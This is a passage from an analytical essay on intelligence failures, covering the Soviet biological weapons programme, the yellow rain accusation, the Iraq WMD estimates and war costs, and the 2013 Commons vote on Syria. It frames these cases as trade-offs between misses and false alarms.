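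The agencies went further in the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), describing secret institutes across the country that would keep small cultures of each agent and send them to civilian microbiology plants when the military needed weapons. This was close to the real arrangement. The agencies did not believe that the new agents were available in large quantities, and they were probably right, because Leitenberg reports that Soviet stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of genetically unmodified strains.

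It is harder to tell how large the agencies thought the programme was. Government censors removed most of both documents before releasing them, and the remaining text has no figures for staff or sites. One detail suggests that the civilian cover worked well. In the released part of the 1985 document, the agencies mention the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov only in his civilian posts, as chief of a Moscow chemistry institute and head of a council that coordinated research at more than 200 scientific institutions. According to Zilinskas, Ovchinnikov was one of the two men who did most to bring about the new weapons programme.

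The agencies failed because they had hardly looked, not because their threshold for raising an alarm was too high. They admitted in the CIA's *Implications of Soviet Use of Chemical and Toxin Weapons* (1983) that intelligence on chemical and biological warfare had suffered from "persistently low priority". The subject was also unusually difficult. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but research on a deadly germ looks much the same whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. In signal detection terms, *d′* was low, so a more lenient cut-off would have led the agencies to accuse many harmless laboratories.

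Outside observers had missed the scale of the Soviet programme and needed an insider to learn it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, describes him as a leading institute director. His account and Alibek's showed how large the programme was.

### What the miss cost

Missing the programme exposed people to a risk but caused no actual harm, because no attack came. How much the miss mattered depends on what Western governments could have done if they had known earlier.

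Diplomacy achieved little after Pasechnik defected, although the British and US governments then had firm knowledge of the programme and the Soviet Union was at its weakest. With the same knowledge in 1975, it would probably have achieved even less. The two governments protested jointly in March 1990, less than five months after the defection. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and senior officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to end the programme, but he left the same military officials in their posts. Russia then stalled talks on inspections until they collapsed in 1996, and its three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

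Earlier knowledge of the programme could have done more for medical defences, especially against smallpox. According to Zilinskas, Soviet scientists had already turned the smallpox virus into a weapon before the expansion of the early 1970s, and they kept working on it afterwards. An effective vaccine existed, but countries were giving up routine vaccination as the disease disappeared, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. As a result, a growing share of people in the West had no immunity to smallpox.

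If Western governments had learned of the weapon when the treaty came into force in 1975, they would have had about 14 more years to prepare before Pasechnik defected, or 17 before Alibek did. These are upper limits, because they assume that governments would have acted at once. Even a few of those years would probably have been enough to build a reserve, since a vaccine already existed and it is easier to keep a production line going than to restart one. The dates are not enough to estimate how many extra doses governments would have had, because that depends on how much vaccine they held at the time and how much more they would have been willing to buy.

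A warning would have been less useful against other agents. The programme also weaponised Marburg virus, which had no vaccine or effective treatment. In 1984 the agencies expected that it would be extremely difficult to develop countermeasures to the wide range of new agents that genetic engineering made possible. The cost of the miss, *M*, was therefore larger where the lost response was stockpiling smallpox vaccine than where it was a diplomatic protest or a search for a Marburg treatment, because the vaccine was the most likely to work.

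### The yellow rain accusation

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said in Berlin that Soviet-backed forces were using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) traces the charge to refugees from Laos. Many were Hmong, a hill people the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces during the Vietnam War. After the communists won in 1975, Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a sticky yellow liquid that sounded like rain when it landed. They said it caused vomiting, blisters, bleeding and death. By the end of 1981 there were reports of 260 attacks in Laos with at least 6,500 deaths, and of 124 attacks in Cambodia with 981 deaths.

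The symptoms did not match any known chemical weapon, but in July 1981 Sharon Watson, a US Army toxicologist, noticed that they resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins that moulds produce on grain. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported three of these toxins in a leaf sample from Cambodia, and a chemist at Rutgers University found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained in Thailand. Soviet scientists had studied the toxins intensively after mouldy grain killed thousands of people in 1944. Defectors from Laos and Vietnam also described Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons.

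In February 1982 the agencies conceded that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role, but they called the case "thoroughly convincing" and said that Soviet-made toxins were the hypothesis that best fitted the evidence. By September 1983 they were calling it the only hypothesis consistent with all the evidence, and they reported finding no false positives in their checks.

### Pollen and bees

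In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. US officials then proposed that the weapon's makers had added pollen to carry the toxins into people's lungs, a combination Watson called "a very clever, clever mixture".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that he and others found the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots contained the same mix, even on a single leaf. The grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts went to Thailand and watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Villagers in eastern China had reported the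 same thing in 1976. They too called it yellow rain, and some thought aircraft had sprayed poison.

Government scientists in several countries examined at least 100 yellow samples from alleged attacks, and every one was mainly pollen. When investigators showed bee droppings to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, the refugees identified the droppings as the poison.

Other laboratories also failed to find the toxins:

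| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Toxins found |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine | In nearly 40% |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 from the environment | None |
| Porton Down | About 50 from the environment, 20 from people | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

Defenders of the accusation replied that the toxins had broken down before these tests. According to Tucker, a US Navy researcher found that the toxins disappear from the surface of leaves in less than a week. But if they break down that quickly, the positive results are also in doubt. The Minnesota laboratory reported its highest concentration in a sample that it received seven months after the alleged attack. Army experiments on monkeys showed that a blood test could detect poisoning reliably only within about six hours, yet most of the refugees from Laos gave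 blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

The Minnesota laboratory also found toxins in people who had not reported an attack. In 1987 a US military intelligence analyst listed its results for 146 such people and counted 24 positives, or 16%. If the results are taken at face value, an alleged victim was less than two and a half times as likely to test positive as someone in the comparison group. That would be weak evidence of an attack even if the groups had been properly matched. Nobody had checked that they ate the same food, and mouldy grain could have put the toxins in anyone's blood.

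The interviews were weak evidence too. A US Army team that went to Thailand in 1979 spoke only to refugees who said they had seen or suffered chemical attacks, so it could not learn how many of their neighbours would have contradicted them. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments started checking the stories in November 1983. One man who had claimed to have seen an attack "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about it. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened had never seen one. From December 1983 to June 1984 the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical confirmation of any. Nobody ever recovered a shell, rocket or bomb containing toxin.

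### What is still in dispute

Bee droppings explain the yellow spots but not the illnesses. Meselson suggested that villagers had eaten mouldy food at the time of year when the bees were active, and had connected their illness with the spots. He and Robinson also point to ordinary disease, battle injuries and tear gas as possible causes. Tucker records the objections that reports from widely separated places matched independent intelligence on military operations, that bees would not single out rebel villages, and that there was no record of people in Southeast Asia falling ill from these toxins in their food.

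Meselson and Robinson conclude that the attackers used no chemical or biological weapons except riot-control agents such as tear gas. Tucker is less sure. He thinks the attackers may have used an unidentified chemical, since US troops reported four incidents with unknown incapacitating agents in Vietnam in 1968 and 1969. Alibek told him that he could not imagine the Soviet Union making large amounts of these toxins without his knowledge, but Alibek was not familiar with the chemical weapons programme. The US government had not withdrawn the accusation when Meselson and Robinson wrote, although Robert Gates admitted at his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA that the charge about chemical warfare in Afghanistan was false. On this evidence, it is quite possible that attackers used irritant chemicals in Laos, but very unlikely that aircraft sprayed Soviet-made toxins there.

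Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the decision to speak out. He told Tucker that thousands of lives might have depended on it and that "the world is not a courtroom". This is a good argument for a low action threshold for some responses. Tucker suggests that a preponderance of evidence may be enough to express concern or ask for an inspection, while punishing a state should require something closer to the proof needed in a criminal trial. Haig went well beyond expressing concern when he publicly accused the Soviet Union before other laboratories had confirmed the results. A low threshold also does not excuse leading questions or badly matched comparison groups, because they weaken the evidence at any threshold.

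Fear of missing a real threat was probably not the only motive. Critics said the administration wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union and justify new American chemical weapons. Officials also shifted the burden of proof onto those who doubted them. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* quotes a State Department spokesman who in 1984 dismissed talk of natural causes as "continued unsupported speculation" that distracted from the real issues.

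### Whether the accusation shielded the real programme

People may ignore a sound warning after an earlier one has proved false (the cry-wolf effect). The yellow rain accusation could have had this effect on warnings about the real Soviet programme, because officials linked the two. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the administration repeated the toxin charge in its reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations from 1984 to 1987. The agencies also treated yellow rain as an established fact in their secret estimates of 1984 and 1985. Readers who came to doubt the charge therefore had a reason to doubt the other claims in these documents.

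The most direct evidence concerns a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which US officials correctly blamed on a military biological plant and Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Meselson was sceptical of the American explanation, and the National Security Archive connects his scepticism with the failure of the yellow rain accusation. But other scientists had a separate reason for doubt, because the anthrax could have escaped from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. One scientist's reasoning is also weak evidence of how governments behaved.

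Allied governments resisted the yellow rain charge. In 1983 the agencies complained that Europeans had suspected propaganda from the start and feared for arms control talks. But these governments doubted the accusation itself, which was weak, and they did so before the bee explanation was proposed. When Pasechnik gave Britain much better evidence in 1989, the British and US governments believed him and quickly acted on it. Their response is evidence against lasting damage from the yellow rain charge, at least among officials, but it does not show how they would have treated weaker evidence of the real programme in 1985.

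The false alarm may have helped the agencies find the real programme. In their 1983 estimate, they used yellow rain to argue for more collection and analysis on biological weapons, and reported that their recent attention to Soviet toxin research had already revealed new information. In an estimate completed four months later, they correctly judged that the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering to develop weapons.

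## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: how an underestimate led to an overestimate

US agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1990, and the shock of discovering this helped lead them to overestimate the programmes in October 2002. They judged then that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush cited these weapons when he ordered the invasion of March 2003, but the searchers who followed the troops did not find them. The agencies also missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme and probably raised a false alarm over yellow rain, but in those cases neither error clearly led to the other.

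The most detailed account of the error is the *Case Study* by the Robb-Silberman Commission, which Bush appointed and which reported in 2005. The commission had full access to the classified record and interviewed hundreds of intelligence officials, but its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence.

### From too low to too high

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agencies had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme. They judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors and defectors revealed that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once and had built four centrifuges. The agencies concluded that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

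They had also underestimated the biological programme. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports, and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who headed his weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted making 30,165 litres.

The agencies stayed cautious about nuclear weapons for several more years. In 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years, and some foreign help, to produce the material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that the work had started, but six years had passed since the war, so they could not say whether that period had already begun. Inspections ended in 1998, when Saddam blocked the inspectors' work. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme.

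Their estimate of October 2002 was much more alarming. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for weapons, checked it against what was there:

| | Estimate of October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
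| Biological | Iraq had weapons (high confidence) and mobile factories | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and there was no sign of mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there was no credible sign of new production |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. They were also partly right about intent, because the Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

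Nobody had seen the 500 tonnes of chemical weapons that the agencies thought Iraq might have. In 1999 they had estimated the stockpile at 10 to 100 tonnes, mainly because Iraq's accounts of what it had made and destroyed did not add up. They thought Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from ingredients that were also unaccounted for. In 2002 satellite photographs showed ammunition depots with tanker trucks of a type that had carried chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from the number of shipments that it must be making new ones. They based the 500-tonne upper limit partly on how much Iraq had held before the Gulf War.

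Analysts built each judgment on an uncertain one and did not carry the uncertainty forward, which the Robb-Silberman Commission calls "layering". If a conclusion needs three steps, and each is 70% likely given the one before, the conclusion is only 34% likely.

### How the burden of proof moved

The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq still had weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors. But the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Team B had done the same with Soviet submarine detection in 1976.

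The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Few people could have provided it. According to the Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy his stocks.

The National Intelligence Council later observed that in 2002 analysts worried about facing "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, and cited what they had learned after the Gulf War. Analysts who assume that most of a programme is hidden will take every small sign of it as evidence of something much larger.

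Evidence should raise the probability of a threat only if it is more likely when the threat is real than when it isn't. A guilty state and an innocent one will both deny having a weapon, so a denial should change the estimate very little. An unsuccessful search should lower the estimate, and a more thorough search should lower it more. Analysts often treated both denials and failed searches as signs of guilt. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, cites a CIA memo stating that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors for Iraq's supposed biological production units "indicate they are well hidden".

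### The aluminium tubes

The tubes were the main evidence for the nuclear judgment. In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and it obtained samples when a shipment was intercepted. Such a tube could serve as the rotor of a centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at great speed to enrich it, or as the body of a small artillery rocket. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets.

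The evidence for rockets was strong. The tubes had the same alloy and exact dimensions as those Iraq had used in its 81-millimetre rockets and declared to inspectors in 1996. They would also have made poor centrifuges. The Energy Department calculated from tests at its Oak Ridge laboratory that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

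The CIA relied on specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, who said that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets but did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". If Iraq had said they were for centrifuges, that would also have confirmed the analysts' view, so nothing Iraq said could have counted against it.

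Some suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had demanded unusually precise tubes. The Survey Group found that Iraq was accepting less precise ones for the same rockets just before the war. The group concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of improving accuracy, and partly to protect themselves from a demanding boss.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The Niger reports turned out to rest on forged documents. One of the department's analysts told the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. This probably reflects both fear of missing a real threat and fear of the politics. Only the State Department's intelligence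 bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment as a whole.

The lenient threshold was only part of what went wrong. There was also a failure of skill, because analysts relied on a source whom nobody had properly checked. Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological factories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who was lying. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, and US military intelligence passed on almost 100 of his reports without checking them. His story also affected the chemical estimate. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports pushed them the other way.

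### Two standards in one British committee

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made a similar error, but only about some of the weapons. Stinson (2004) reports in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* that a committee under Lord Butler, a retired senior civil servant, spent five months reviewing the British intelligence and found "serious flaws". *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of a later British inquiry's report, quotes Butler's comparison of the assessments.

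Butler's committee was impressed by the assessments of Iraq's nuclear capability. Their drafters had considered alternative hypotheses and openly explained where and why earlier assessments had been wrong. The assessments of chemical and biological weapons were less complete. Their drafters had "used a different 'burden of proof'" when testing Iraq's declarations, and had leaned towards the worst case without always telling readers.

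The same committee was assessing the same deceitful government, so Iraq's history of concealment did not force anyone to reverse the burden of proof. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since chemical and biological weapons use more equipment with civilian purposes and are easier to hide. But harder-to-read evidence should have made the committee less certain, and it became more suspicious instead. On the aluminium tubes, the committee was more careful than most US agencies. It agreed that Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges but noted that it had no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear programme.

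The public saw less of this caution than ministers did. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, from the same inquiry, Butler found that the judgments in the government's published dossier went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available", though not beyond them. The dossier left out warnings that experienced readers would have seen in the original assessments. The published US estimate also left out a caveat. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows that the secret version opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that" and so presents the judgment as fact.

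### What the analysts feared and what the politicians feared

Analysts told the Robb-Silberman Commission that, with war approaching, they leaned towards the worst case because US troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. The estimate did not mention this. By contrast, the CIA told readers of its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaida that it had been deliberately aggressive in drawing connections.

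The generals and members of Congress were reading the same document, the generals to decide whether to give soldiers protective suits and Congress to decide whether to invade. A worst-case estimate was suitable for the first decision, because the suits cost little and could save many lives, but invading called for much stronger evidence.

Politicians also feared missing a threat. Cheney said the government should treat even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon as a certainty, a rule since known as the "one percent doctrine". If he had applied the same rule to invading Iraq, the quality of the estimate would hardly have mattered, because a 10% probability that Iraq had banned weapons would have justified the war as easily as a 90% one.

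Jervis reports that Bush later said he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about the weapons, because Saddam wanted them and sanctions and inspections could at best slow him down. If a tyrant's wish for weapons is reason enough for war, Jervis remarks, "neither spies nor satellites are needed". Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had described a stricter standard before the war, saying in September 2002 that anyone considering a pre-emptive war "would want to have very good intelligence". The British government needed evidence that Iraq was breaking UN resolutions, but according to Cordon (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*, Butler found that what it had when it began to consider military action in March 2002 was "insufficiently robust" to show this.

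The argument also depended on what Iraq would do with the weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior US intelligence officer, on a less-noticed judgment in the analysis. The agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. If Iraq was likely to use its weapons only when attacked, a war would prevent little harm, so *M* was small and the threshold for war was high, even for someone certain that the weapons existed.

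### The dispute over political pressure

The commission found no evidence that any analyst had changed a judgment because of political pressure. The analysts all denied doing so, as did those the CIA's ombudsman interviewed. But the commission accepted that intense interest from politicians had shaped the atmosphere, and that some analysts sensed that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome.

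Critics thought this understated the problem. Ellen Laipson, vice-chair of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that asking analysts whether they had ever changed their wording under pressure was too narrow. Agencies reward analysts for working well with policymakers, and these policymakers openly disdained views that differed from their own. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) cites Cheney's repeated visits to CIA headquarters, officials' demands for raw intelligence, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees set up in the Pentagon. It concludes that the sudden change in the estimates in 2002 suggests undue influence but does not prove it.

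Denials are also weak evidence, since few people would admit they had given in to pressure. When a Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, who had led a CIA review, that the committee could find nobody who had felt pressured, Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

Jervis tried to settle the question by comparing cases. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the services were partly repeating one another's reports and sometimes analysis. His other comparisons are better. The CIA reached its view of the tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure, and the agencies refused to endorse the claim that Iraq was working with al-Qaida, although officials pressed them hard to do so.

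Pressure therefore probably did not create the belief that Iraq had weapons, but it may well have kept analysts from revising it. UN inspectors returned in the autumn of 2002, found no trace of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and saw the aluminium tubes being used for rockets. The American and British agencies still did not reassess their conclusions. Jervis suspects that by then people saw the war as settled. When one CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims, his boss answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Managers resisted corrections even after the invasion. Two analysts who pressed for corrections told the commission that they were then made to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre.

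### Whether better analysis would have reached a different answer

Jervis accepts that the analysts made serious and avoidable errors. But he argues that without those errors they would have been less certain, but would not have reached the opposite conclusion. As he puts it, the evidence was good enough to convict Saddam in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial.

Nobody at the time, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, proposed anything close to the truth. The truth was very strange. Saddam had destroyed his weapons but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have them. His scientists did not explain what had happened to some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger.

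His argument works best for chemical and biological weapons. Without Curveball and the trucks, the agencies would probably have kept to their 1999 estimates that Iraq had up to 100 tonnes of chemical agent and was probably still working on biological weapons. There was some evidence against even those estimates. Kamel had told interviewers after he defected that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material, and Laipson writes that UN inspectors had begun to doubt in the 1990s that any stockpiles remained. But a careful analyst could still have been suspicious.

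The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and the commission found that the other evidence did not make a persuasive case. If the agencies had interpreted the tubes correctly, they would probably have kept their December 2000 view that Iraq had taken no major steps toward rebuilding the programme. They could not have said that Saddam had given up for good, but finding no sign of a revived programme would have been a different conclusion from the one they reached, not just a less certain version of it.

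Good analysis would also have continued after October 2002, because the agencies could have learned a lot by waiting for the inspectors' results. According to Jervis, Butler's committee found that the inspectors had time to follow up only half of the leads that Britain gave them, so they could have missed weapons that existed. Suppose, for illustration, that the agencies had put the chance that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons at 70% in October 2002. If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding weapons that existed, finding none should have lowered the estimate to 54%. If they had an 80% chance, it should have fallen to 32%.

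### Whether less certainty would have changed the vote

Congress voted by a wide margin to authorise the war in October 2002, days after the agencies finished the estimate and before the inspectors returned. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue in *Superforecasting* (quoted in Econlib, 2015) that a less certain estimate might have made a huge difference. If some members would support an invasion only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, an estimate of 60% or 70% would not have satisfied them.

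A different estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes would probably not have changed Bush's mind. His administration had not asked for the estimate. Richard Durbin, a Democratic senator, requested it on 9 September 2002, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. Jervis thinks new information would not have diverted Bush after he began moving towards war in the winter of 2001–02. But he thinks many Democrats, many members of Britain's governing Labour Party and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, overcame their reluctance only because they believed Iraq's weapons programmes were growing. Without their support, Bush would have found it harder to start the war.

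Under the threshold formula, an estimate of 65% should have dissuaded any member who thought a mistaken war would do at least twice as much harm as wrongly leaving Iraq alone. Given the deaths and expense that followed, that was not an extreme view. The estimate would not have changed the votes of members who thought the two errors were about equally bad, or who voted for the resolution mainly to threaten Saddam into accepting inspections. Nobody knows how many members were in each group, so we cannot say that the resolution would have failed.

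Correctly identifying what the aluminum tubes were for would probably have changed more votes in Congress than stating a lower probability. Members would then have been deciding whether to go to war over chemical and biological weapons alone, and intelligence agencies had suspected for more than ten years that Iraq was hiding those.

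## What the Iraq error cost: the war and the loss of credibility

The threshold formula needs a value for *F*, the harm done by acting against a threat that does not exist. The invasion of Iraq is one of the few cases where anyone has tried to measure this harm, and researchers have spent twenty years counting the deaths and adding up the financial costs. The false estimate may also have done a second kind of harm, because people who remembered it had a reason to disbelieve later warnings, including true ones.

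### Deaths

American losses are the best documented. The National's *What did the US war in Iraq ultimately cost* (2023) cites the Pentagon's count of 4,431 US military and civilian deaths and almost 32,000 wounded. The count excludes veterans who later killed themselves. Britain lost 179 service personnel.

Far more Iraqis died, and nobody knows exactly how many. The lowest figures come from Iraq Body Count's *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, a database that British and American volunteers started in January 2003. The main database counts only documented violent deaths of civilians, so it misses unreported violent deaths and deliberately leaves out people who died because a hospital had closed or the water was dirty.

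Household surveys can pick up some of those deaths. Interviewers ask a random sample of families who has died, and researchers scale the answers up to the whole population. Three large surveys did this in Iraq. The Iraqi government and the World Health Organization ran the Iraq Family Health Survey in 2006 and 2007. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) and *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected at the pre-war rate.

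| Source | What it measures | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Documented violent deaths of civilians | Since March 2003 | 187,499–211,046 |
| Iraq Body Count | Violent deaths, including combatants | Since March 2003 | 300,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Violent deaths, from 9,345 households | To June 2006 | 151,000 (range 104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | Excess deaths, from about 1,850 households | To mid-2006 | 655,000 (range 393,000–943,000) |
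| Hagopian and colleagues | Excess deaths, from about 2,000 households | To mid-2011 | 405,000 (range 48,000–751,000) |

The first two surveys cover almost the same months and cannot both be right. Burnham and colleagues estimated about 600,000 violent deaths, four times the Family Health Survey's figure. The Family Health Survey deserves more weight because it reached five times as many households, although its interviewers could not enter some of the most dangerous areas. A professional association of pollsters also censured Burnham in 2009 for refusing to release basic information about his methods.

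Even the Family Health Survey's figure is about three times the number of civilian deaths that Iraq Body Count had recorded by mid-2006. Combatants account for some of the difference, but the gap suggests that the database missed many deaths in the worst years. The figure of 300,000 violent deaths is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

### Money

Neta Crawford's *Blood and Treasure* (2023), written for the Costs of War project at Brown University, put US spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.79 trillion, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. Her method counts much more than the Pentagon's war budget. As The National notes, the project's figures also cover State Department work, homeland security and interest on government borrowing. They also include the later campaign against Islamic State in Syria, so the invasion of Iraq accounts for most of the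 total but not all of it.

Before the war, the White House budget director had suggested it would cost $50 to 60 billion. Officials who expected a short, cheap war were using far too low a value for *F*, which lowered their threshold before they looked at any intelligence. If a minister thought that a mistaken war would do as much harm as a mistaken decision to leave Iraq alone, the threshold would be 50%. If the mistaken war would in fact do five times as much harm as the minister expected, the correct threshold would be 83%. Estimating the cost of the war was not the intelligence agencies' job, and better analysis of the aluminium tubes would not have corrected the officials' underestimate.

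### How much of the cost belongs to the estimate

Bush's statement that he would have invaded anyway suggests that the mistaken weapons estimate played only a small part in causing the war. Luis Rueda, who ran the CIA's Iraq operations, says in the BBC's *How the search for Iraq's secret weapons fell apart* that the United States would have invaded "if Saddam Hussein had a rubber band and a paperclip". The British government, by contrast, made the weapons central to its case for war to an uncertain public. A correct estimate would therefore have been more likely to keep Britain out of the war than to prevent it.

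One way to divide the blame is to multiply the war's deaths and financial cost by the chance that a sound estimate would have stopped the war. If the chance was 20%, the flawed estimate's share is 60,000 of the 300,000 violent deaths and about $360 billion of the $1.79 trillion. Even if it was only 5%, the share is 15,000 deaths and about $90 billion. No evidence settles the percentage. Bush's determination to go to war suggests it was low, but claims about weapons had won him the support of reluctant Democrats and Labour members, so it was probably not zero.

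These numbers don't account for what would have happened in Iraq without an invasion. Saddam Hussein would have gone on killing his opponents, and Iraqis might have risen against him in 2011, as Syrians rose against their government. American officials also made decisions after the invasion that did not follow from the estimate, such as dissolving the Iraqi army in May 2003. The true *F* could be well below the death toll, though it is hard to imagine a plausible alternative history that would bring it close to zero.

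### The House of Commons and Syria, 2013

The loss of credibility is harder to trace, because people who reject a warning usually have several reasons. US agencies were already more cautious when they assessed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, but the most public test came in the British Parliament in 2013.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying nerve agent hit suburbs of Damascus. Within three hours, according to Médecins Sans Frontières, three hospitals received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of chemical poisoning, and at least 350 people died. The United States wanted to punish the Syrian government with air strikes. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to join in and recalled Parliament for a debate on 29 August.

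Cameron's motion, printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (2013), accepted that military action might be necessary but did not authorise it. Before any attack, Britain would have to wait for the UN inspectors, go to the Security Council and hold a second vote. The opposition Labour Party proposed an amendment that also left force possible. MPs rejected the amendment by 332 votes to 220 and the government's motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Cameron then ruled out British participation. According to Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, he was the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on a matter of war and peace.

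The intelligence was much better than it had been in 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee said that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before and that there was no credible evidence that the opposition had any. Government forces were attacking the area at the time and had taken precautions that normally accompany the use of chemical weapons. The committee concluded that the government was "highly likely" to be responsible and saw "no plausible alternative scenarios". UN inspectors, who had no mandate to assign blame, confirmed in September that the rockets had carried sarin.

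Cameron knew what he was up against. He told the House that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and spent much of his speech explaining why Syria was different. Members kept returning to Iraq anyway, though they drew different conclusions from it:

- Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, said the failure over Iraq had raised "the bar that we have to get over" before military action.
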